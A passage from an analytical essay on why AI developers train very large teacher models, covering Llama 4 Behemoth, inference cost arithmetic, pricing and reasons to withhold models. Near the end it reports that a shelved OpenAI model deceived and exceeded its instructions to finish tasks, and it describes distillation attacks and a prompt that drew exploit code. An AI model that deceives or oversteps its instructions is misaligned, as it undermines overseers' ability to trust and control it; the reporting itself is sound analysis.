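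In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists at least 18 private variants on the site whose responses to questions about their origin named Llama or Meta. A developer that tests many private variants can publicise the best variant's result and release a different one.

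Yann LeCun, one of Meta's most senior AI researchers, later told the *Financial Times* as he was leaving that the results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun was talking about Llama 4's published benchmarks in general and did not single out Behemoth. But Behemoth's scores deserve more skepticism than Maverick's, because outsiders could download Maverick and discover the problem within days, while they had no way to check Behemoth.

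The released models were mediocre but usable. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks that model 15th of the 101 tracked at the time of release. Scout's headline feature was an input of up to 10 million tokens, but early users found its performance slipping from about 32,000 tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's article.

### From delay to Muse Spark

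The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. According to Nusca's (2025) summary of the story, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, the release had already slipped to June, and Meta now expected it in the autumn or later. Senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress. Meta did not comment and had never publicly committed to a date.

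In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new Superintelligence Lab. The following month the *New York Times* reported that Wang and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The report, quoted by Siegler, cited two people with knowledge of the discussions. According to a TechCrunch summary carried by BusinessGhana, Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and testing stopped when the new lab started work. A spokesperson said Meta would keep releasing leading open models but had never released everything it developed.

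The best available technical explanation is second-hand. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025) relays an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. SemiAnalysis blames Meta's choices about how Behemoth related tokens to one another (its attention mechanism) and how it routed them to experts. According to the firm, those choices favoured large-scale pretraining and left the model poorly suited to the way AI was developing. Meta has not confirmed this.

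At the end of July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the risk from superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might release less. Zuckerberg's reason is hard to apply to Behemoth if the problem was that the model wasn't good enough.

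Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 with closed weights. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that the model ran in Meta's own assistant, that selected partners had access to a private preview, and that Meta hoped to open later versions. Meta called it "small and fast by design" and said it would use it to test its methods before training larger models. With Llama 4, Meta had begun training the large model before it released the small ones. The change in order makes it less likely that Muse Spark learned from a larger Muse model, though Meta could have used some other model as its teacher.

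Muse Spark also scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, about 16 points above Meta's claim for Behemoth, partly because it is a reasoning model. Meta said that its new methods could match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. If that comparison leaves out the compute used for Behemoth's part in training Maverick, the real saving is larger, unless Muse Spark also had a teacher that needed a lot of compute.

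Meta does not seem to have announced that it cancelled Behemoth. By August 2026 its product page, *Llama 4*, offered Scout and Maverick but did not mention Behemoth, while the menu listed two later versions of Muse Spark and a model called Muse Glimmer. If Meta released Behemoth now, it would be of little use except as a research artefact.

### Teacher by design, or failed flagship?

One reading is that Meta always meant Behemoth mainly as a teacher. The announcement repeatedly calls it one. Codistillation also takes planning, because the developer has to feed the same text to both models and capture the teacher's predictions during training. Meta can't have turned to teaching as a fallback after Behemoth disappointed, since Maverick was finished before the first reports of trouble. A model with 288 billion active parameters would also have been expensive to serve, and Zuckerberg had said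 in 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built.

The other reading is that Behemoth was a flagship that fell short. Meta said that it hadn't released Behemoth because it was "still training", which would be an odd reason if it had never planned to release the model. Meta also put a lot of work into post-training. It discarded 95% of Behemoth's fine-tuning examples to concentrate on the best ones, ran large-scale reinforcement learning, and rebuilt the software for that stage to handle two trillion parameters. The teaching that Meta described didn't require this work, because it used next-token predictions from pretraining. Meta might have used a post-trained Behemoth to teach later models, but it announced no such plan.

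The press reports also suggest that Behemoth was not meant only as a teacher. They describe a missed launch date and angry executives, but a model built only for teaching would have had no launch date, and executives would have had little reason to be angry about one that had already served its purpose. The reports rely on anonymous sources, but two newspapers independently described weak performance, and the reorganisation that followed is consistent with their account.

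Most likely, Meta planned Behemoth as both a teacher and a product, and only the product plan failed. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can train a public model from a teacher it never releases, but weak evidence that companies build very large models without intending to sell them.

### Learning from an unfinished teacher

Codistillation let Meta use Behemoth as a teacher before knowing whether it would succeed as a product. Scout and Maverick were ready while Behemoth was still in training, so its later failure did not make them worse. If Meta had waited for a finished Behemoth before starting on the students, it might have abandoned Behemoth without ever training them.

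Behemoth could have been a reasonable teacher even if it was a disappointing product, because teaching Scout and Maverick required good next-token predictions, while customers would have wanted strong reasoning and reliable answers. If SemiAnalysis is right that Behemoth's design favoured pretraining at the expense of later stages, that would have hurt the product more than the teaching. Scout and Maverick may have been poorly received because of their own post-training or architecture, so their reception doesn't prove that Behemoth taught them badly.

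Maverick trailed its teacher, Behemoth, by a surprisingly small margin on Meta's figures, 3.9 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 on MMLU Pro, with one-seventeenth of the active parameters. Distillation may have worked very well, or Behemoth may have been weak for its size, and the reports of internal disappointment make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Scores on the same two benchmarks for a Maverick trained without distillation would help to distinguish between these explanations.

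The method also required Meta to commit Maverick's pretraining to Behemoth before knowing how good Behemoth would be, or whether a smaller teacher would have suited a student of Maverick's size better. Mistral, by contrast, could compare finished versions of its larger model and pick the better teacher.

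## Working out whether a very large model can be served at a profit

Behemoth needs about 17 times as much arithmetic per token as Maverick. The cost of serving a model also depends on how many chips it occupies, how many users share them and how quickly each user wants an answer. Whether Meta could have sold Behemoth at a profit depends on that total cost and on what users would have paid.

### The cost of one token

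Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a model of these costs at Epoch AI and compared it with the speeds and prices of companies that serve open models. The calculation has six parts:

1. Arithmetic. Each token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters.
2. Memory. The chips must hold every parameter, not just the active ones. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte (TB).
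3. Memory bandwidth. For each new token, the chips have to read parameters out of memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.
4. Batch size. The chips work on many users' next tokens at once, and one reading of the parameters serves the whole batch.
5. Stored context. For each user, the chips keep intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation (the KV cache) and read them again for each new token.
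6. Links between chips. A large model is split across many chips, which have to exchange results several times in each layer.

Two formulas combine them:

time per token = max(bytes read / memory bandwidth, FLOP / arithmetic speed) + time for exchanges between chips

cost per token = number of chips × price per chip-second × time per token / batch size

The first formula takes the larger of the two terms because a chip can read and calculate at the same time.

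Erdil assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour, holds 80 gigabytes (GB), reads about 2.5 TB per second in practice and performs about 1.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At one byte each, Behemoth's nearly 2 trillion parameters would fill 25 of these chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so Behemoth needs four servers, or 32 chips, at $64 an hour. Together, the chips can read all the parameters in about 25 milliseconds.

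| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 ms | 40 | $9.00 |
| 500 | 25 ms | 40 | $0.90 |
| 2,000 | 26 ms | 39 | $0.23 |
| 4,000 | 51 ms | 19 | $0.23 |

Adding users costs nothing up to about 2,000, because the chips have to read the parameters anyway. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and a bigger batch only makes everyone wait longer. The costs in the table are minimums, since they leave out stored context and communication between chips.

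Maverick fits on one server, which costs $16 an hour. Serving it to 500 users would cost about $0.18 per million tokens, a fifth of Behemoth's cost. This is because reading from memory is the bottleneck at that load, and Behemoth has five times as many total parameters. The gap widens to 17-fold only when both models have enough users to keep the arithmetic units busy, which for Maverick means about 6,700 at once on one server.

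Long conversations make a model much more expensive to serve. Mistral Large 2, one of Erdil's examples, stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context, or 36 GB for a 100,000-token conversation. Meta hasn't published Behemoth's figure. If it were the same, the 560 GB left over on 32 chips would hold only 15 such conversations. Erdil calculates that reading that much context would add about $6 to the cost of a million output tokens, however large the batch. The amount stored depends on the model's design, and DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token.

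The exchanges between chips mostly affect speed. An H100 can receive 450 GB per second from the other chips in its server but only 50 GB per second from chips in other servers. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 per token. By the paper's formula, fixed delays alone add about 3.6 milliseconds per token on one server and 7.6 milliseconds on four.

Input tokens are cheaper to process than output tokens because the chips can process a whole prompt in parallel but have to generate an answer one token at a time. Erdil estimates that this should make short inputs about three times cheaper than outputs.

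### Paying for speed

An operator can speed up each user's answer by splitting the language model across more chips, so that each chip reads less of it from memory. But the chips must also exchange data, which takes longer as their number grows, so each extra chip helps less. In Erdil's model, a sensible setup for Llama 3.1 405B uses 8 chips and gives each user 61 tokens per second, at $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed possible at any cost is 122 tokens per second, on 48 chips.

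Larger models are also slower. As a rule of thumb, the best practical speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 56 for Llama 3.1 405B, close to what the fastest providers using NVIDIA chips achieved.

Anthropic and OpenAI now charge directly for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch jobs, which customers must wait for, twice the standard price for fast mode, and three times for "ultrafast", which will rise to six times in March 2027. The fastest tokens will then cost 12 times as much as the slowest ones from the same model.

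Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text. The small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass, keeping those that pass a statistical test. The output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B runs twice as fast, for about the same cost per token, if it accepts 80% of the proposals. A distilled student should be good at drafting because it was trained to predict what its teacher would write, so distilling a small model may also make the large one easier to sell.

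### Paying for long reasoning

Customers pay for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer therefore costs 11 times as much per answer as one that replies directly.

In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked both OpenAI models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high reasoning effort and 88.71 cents at the maximum. Sol's price per token is a quarter of Astra's, but its drawing at maximum effort cost 13.69 cents, more than Astra's at high effort.

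The same task can cost very different amounts on two models with the same price per token, because one may use more tokens. Anthropic charged the same per token for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but the new version splits the same text into up to 35% more tokens and reasons for longer at high effort. Anthropic says that total token use still improved on its own coding test. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The two models have the same standard price per token. OpenAI chose the test, and a 20-fold difference is unlikely to hold for most work.

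A larger model can also use fewer tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 with about a fifth of the tokens. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so the total cost was about the same. Behemoth would have needed to finish its work in a seventeenth of Maverick's tokens to match Maverick's total computation. That was unlikely because neither model reasoned at length before answering, so there were few tokens to cut.

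### When Maverick's training pays for itself

Suppose Meta has a finished Behemoth and can either serve it or train Maverick and serve that instead. Counting only FLOP:

- Training Maverick takes 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Each token served by Maverick instead of Behemoth saves 2 × (288 − 17) billion, or about 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP.
- The saving repays the training after about 4 trillion tokens.
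- If Meta also had to run Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's training text, that would add about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the break-even point would rise to about 28 trillion tokens.

Codistillation puts Meta closer to the lower figure. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach 4 trillion in about six weeks and 28 trillion in about nine months.

Counting chip time instead of FLOPs gives similar results. At $2 an hour, Maverick's 2.38 million GPU-hours would cost $4.8 million. With 500 users in each batch, Maverick saves about $0.72 per million tokens, so Meta breaks even after 6.6 trillion tokens. Adding 9 million GPU-hours for separate Behemoth passes raises that to about 32 trillion. The two methods agree partly by luck, because the FLOP count leaves out memory and assumes chips are equally efficient in training and serving.

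Both versions leave out the roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Behemoth. That is correct if Behemoth already exists, because Meta has used that compute either way. Counting it would raise the FLOP break-even to about 100 trillion tokens, but it would wrongly attribute the savings from serving a smaller model to the teacher. Before training Behemoth, Meta could have trained Maverick without a teacher, and that Maverick would have cost just as much to run. Training a teacher only for distillation improves the student's quality but doesn't make it cheaper to serve.

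The calculation also leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and post-training. It assumes that a token from Maverick is worth the same as one from Behemoth. If customers would pay much more for Behemoth's answers, replacing it with Maverick could lose money even though every token costs less.

### What developers have charged

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the best-known example of a very large model that left the market quickly. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said OpenAI was still deciding whether to keep offering it to developers through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use a model. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. That was 30 times GPT-4o's input price and 15 times its output price, according to figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the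 API, leaving developers in limbo*.

Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14, 2025. It explained that the new GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities "at much lower cost and latency" (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4.1's input price was $2.

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, but it is hard to see 15 to 30 times the value in OpenAI's own results. Testers preferred its answers 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. It scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against GPT-4o's 38.2%. But it scored only 36.7% on competition mathematics, where OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. Some customers did miss it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, one user wrote that GPT-4.1 was far behind GPT-4.5 in their own tests. Another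 was sad to lose GPT-4.5 but had hesitated to keep using it because of the cost.

At first, Anthropic's largest models also looked as if they might be too expensive to serve at a profit. In a draft announcement that leaked in March 2026, Anthropic described its coming Claude Mythos model as very expensive to serve and very expensive for customers to use. In April, it priced Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus 4.6. But by June it was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, for 60% less than Mythos Preview.

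| Model | Date of the price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | $2.50 | $10 |
| o1 | Early 2025 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | April 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected customers) | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
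| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |

Anthropic kept the price the same when it upgraded Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and cut it by a fifth with Fable 5.2. OpenAI also cut its price by a fifth between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The output price of Anthropic's most capable class of model fell by 68% in seven months.

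### Why a price is not a cost

Fable 5's price was 60% lower than Mythos Preview's two months earlier. Computing costs usually fall far more slowly, so if the two models cost about the same to run, at least one of the prices is a poor guide to cost. Mythos Preview was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security flaws, and Anthropic could have set its $125 price to ration scarce capacity, recover some of its costs or make a normal profit.

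Competition affects prices too. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 and $50, and their successors both cost $8 and $40. Two companies using different chips and models are unlikely to have identical costs. Forkast argues that both companies held to the same price in September to protect their profit margins before going public. That motive is a guess, but it is reasonable to think each company was watching the other's price.

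Competition keeps prices closer to costs when several companies serve the same open model. Erdil found that providers of Llama 3 charged less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge more because no one else develops their models, and neither publishes its cost per token.

Developers also charge the same rate for work that costs them very different amounts. A short question and a long conversation with a large stored context may have the same price per output token. Some developers partly correct for this in their pricing. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's input price doubles and its output price rises by half for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens.

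A high price can also reflect low demand. Keeping one copy of a Behemoth-sized model running on 32 H100s costs about $560,000 a year, whether anyone uses it or not. That is trivial for OpenAI or Meta, so lack of customers alone would not have forced either to withdraw a model. The larger cost is probably giving up other uses of the chips. In its GPT-4.5 launch announcement, OpenAI said it had to balance "supporting current capabilities with building future models". When chips are scarce, a company can have reason to replace a model that earns more than the rent on its chips, if a smaller model or a training run would make better use of them.

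The leaked Anthropic draft is more useful than the price list in one respect, because it discusses cost. But it gives no figure for "very expensive", and a company about to charge a high price has a reason to say its costs are high. The draft is decent evidence that Mythos cost more to run than Opus, but weak evidence of how much more.

### Why released models shrank

The idea that giant models are uneconomic fits the history of 2023 and 2024 well. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that leading models shrank by roughly a factor of ten after GPT-4, which had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil put GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion.

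Neither company had published a size, so Erdil estimated sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. A cost calculation for H200 chips suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and the estimate for Sonnet was even less certain. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, supported the general trend by outperforming the original GPT-4 on benchmarks.

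Erdil gave several reasons for the change. Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so developers were spending more on inference and had more to gain from small models trained on extra data. Newer scaling research had found that developers should train smaller models on more text for a given amount of compute. Reasoning models made fast, cheap tokens more valuable. Distillation let small models perform better than their size would suggest, and Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably learned from larger models.

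But Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow by less than a factor of ten over three years. The first forecast is hard to score because few developers publish sizes. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet, and in 2026 DeepSeek released an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, close to the figure for GPT-4. But the analyst firm Omdia finds that the parameter counts of leading models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). Any such average must rely on open models and guesses about closed ones, so it may miss growth in the closed models, which matter most here.

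Prices are weak evidence that the best models have grown. The leading models now charge $40 per million output tokens, four times GPT-4o's price, even though newer chips do more work per dollar. Higher profit margins and customers' willingness to pay for much better answers could explain part of the increase.

### What newer chips change

Eight-chip servers limited how efficiently large models could be served. A model too big for one server had to send data over much slower links for every token, and its parameters took up memory that could have been used to serve more users. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which became available in quantity during 2025, links 72 chips closely enough for them to work almost as one. It has about 13.4 TB of memory, which it can read at a total of 576 TB per second. Google's recent TPUs also work in large, closely linked groups.

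Suppose a provider serves Behemoth to users with 100,000-token conversations, again assuming 36 GB of stored context for each. The table compares equal numbers of older H100 chips, at $2 an hour each, and newer GB200 chips, at an assumed $3.50. Both get 75% of their official memory bandwidth.

| | 72 H100s in nine servers | One GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 5.8 TB | 13.4 TB |
| Memory left for stored context | 3.8 TB | 11.4 TB |
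| Users at once | 104 | 316 |
| Time per token | 32 ms | 31 ms |
| Rent per hour | $144 | $252 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $12 | $7 |

The newer system serves three times as many users at about the same speed, and the cost per token falls by nearly half. The comparison understates the newer system's advantage because it leaves out the traffic between the nine H100 servers. The benefit is also larger for bigger models. A model with 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits would take up 5 TB. The H100s would then have room for only about 20 of these users, while the newer system would have room for more than 200.

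Newer chips do most to reduce the cost of total parameters. Extra active parameters add arithmetic to every token. But if the number of active parameters stays the same and there are enough users to fill the batches, a developer with a big enough system can add experts without adding much to the cost of each token. This is one reason to doubt that a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to serve.

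The claim that giant models cannot be served profitably is therefore too strong for a model of Behemoth's size. Even the $12 estimate for long conversations on old chips is well below the $40 that OpenAI and Anthropic now charge. The real cost would be higher, because demand varies during the day and no operator reaches these ideal figures, but it could triple and still be below $40. Meta's difficulty was that few customers would have paid close to $40 for Behemoth when reasoning models already matched or beat it on some tests. GPT-4.5 had a similar problem at $150.

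A model can be too large to serve at a profit. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens and produce only 10 to 20 tokens per second. That is close to the cost of hiring a person for some tasks. Erdil guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would outperform the larger model by reasoning for longer. Newer chips have lowered the cost of serving a 100-trillion-parameter model, but probably not by enough to attract most customers.

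Whether a large model is profitable to serve can also depend on timing, because a developer may finish training before it has enough of the chips that would make the model cheap to serve. The developer might restrict access for a few months, use the model to teach smaller ones, and sell it more widely once the chips arrive. Anthropic's path from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 is consistent with that, though the company's stated reason for the delay was the risk of misuse in cyberattacks.

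## Deciding whether to sell, restrict or withhold the large model

A developer that could serve a large model at a profit can offer it to everyone, limit it to selected customers, or keep it for its own staff. It can use the model as a teacher in all three cases. Google, for example, sold Gemini 1.5 Pro and also used it to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash. So a developer that keeps a teacher internal must have some reason besides distillation.

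### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos class of models went from restricted access to general sale in nine weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | It extends access to about 150 more |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
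| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 goes on sale |
| 6 October | Anthropic lets security teams apply for three levels of access to its models' cyber abilities |

Anthropic said in its April announcement, which Willison quotes, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to let customers use models of that class eventually. It still published a 244-page model card, which, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

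Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually replies instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards.

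The June suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

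### Scarce chips

Ben Thompson made the best-known economic argument for restricting Mythos in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (Stratechery, April 2026). A company that owns AI chips will run them constantly, because electricity costs far less than the chips. The real cost of serving a model is therefore the opportunity cost, the value of what else those chips could have done. For example, Microsoft's finance chief told investors that its cloud business would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the company's newest AI chips. Microsoft gave many of them to its own products and researchers instead.

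Thompson argued that Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing models, and that offering Mythos to subscribers, who don't pay for each use, would have made the shortage much worse.

The opportunity cost of selling the large model can be high. Given the serving costs of Meta's two models, the company would have to charge five to 17 times Maverick's price for Behemoth, depending on the number of users, to earn as much from the same chips. This assumes that Meta could find buyers for all the extra Maverick tokens. The chips are also needed for research.

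But a shortage of chips explains a limited or expensive release better than it explains no release at all. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers on most plans spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it for the first week, then charged them by use. A high price would also have limited demand. Thompson expected Anthropic to buy more computing capacity too, at a painfully high price.

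### Copying by rivals

A developer may also withhold a model to prevent adversarial distillation. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that competitors need access to a model before they can train on its outputs.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

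None of these methods works on a model that has no customers, so a competitor would have to steal the model's parameters or break into the developer's systems. Restricting access to a model gives some of the same protection, because a competitor would find it much harder to hide among 200 vetted organisations than among millions of ordinary accounts. However, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that withholding Mythos made its parameters a more attractive target for thieves.

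A developer can also sell the model but hide its reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes this as a way to protect dangerous abilities from distillation. OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on data containing a stronger model's exact reasoning, and others on data containing only the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

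In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

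Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Even a 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples that DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason. But Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) indicates that the defences mainly restrict access to Claude's reasoning, so the remaining exchanges would probably be less useful as training samples.

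Both companies are evaluating their own defences, and both want the US government to act against Chinese competitors. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation a standard industry technique and training on closed models a long-standing grey area.

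Even if distillation helps rivals a lot, withholding one teacher gives limited protection, because rivals can also distill other companies' models or the released student. If the student has learned most of the teacher's abilities, rivals can copy many of them from it, so withholding the teacher mainly protects the abilities the student didn't learn.

### Misuse

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger of misuse. The model's system card, quoted by WaveSpeed, attributes the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave it first to organisations that could fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

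This argument favours delaying release. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. After that, withholding Mythos would no longer keep the ability from attackers, and defenders would need it more.

One objection to restricting the model is that it concentrates power. Platformer quotes journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held ways to break into almost every well-known software project. Giving more defenders access to the model reduces this concentration but makes a leak more likely.

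Misuse is also a poor reason to withhold a teacher while selling its students, if the students learn the dangerous skill. The risk depends on what a model can do, and smaller models catch up. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a cybersecurity test score of 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a model from the class above. Anthropic now restricts advanced cyber abilities regardless of model size, and security teams have to apply to use those of Opus 5.5 and even the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

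### Poor value and failed tests

Sometimes the large model isn't good enough to sell, as with Behemoth, which had disappointing internal tests. A large model can also lose its lead soon after release. Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. By early October Anthropic was offering Opus 5.5, which outscored Fable 5.1 on almost every test in the comparison Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 regained the lead in November. A developer still preparing to launch Fable 5.1 in early October might reasonably have cancelled it.

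However, poor value is rarely enough reason to refuse customers. Some will pay for a small advantage on their hardest work, and Anthropic said Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. If the developer has spare chips, it can charge a high price and serve the few who want the model. It has more reason to withdraw the model if chips are scarce or a weak flagship would hurt its reputation.

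A model can also be very capable but fail on safety. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

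OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in order to complete a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

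The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A developer with no competitive model on the market would have faced a harder choice.

GPT-6.1 Astra's name suggests an update to GPT-6 Astra, and nothing public indicates that it was larger, so it is not evidence that OpenAI keeps a giant teacher. Its faults would also make it a risky teacher. A student trained on a deceptive model's text might learn some of the deception, so the developer would have to filter the training data carefully or distill only narrow skills such as mathematics.

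### The cost of holding back

Withholding a strong model means giving up revenue. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic recommended it for customers' hardest work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Demand was strong when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but some of it came from Chinese developers who wanted to copy the model, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*.

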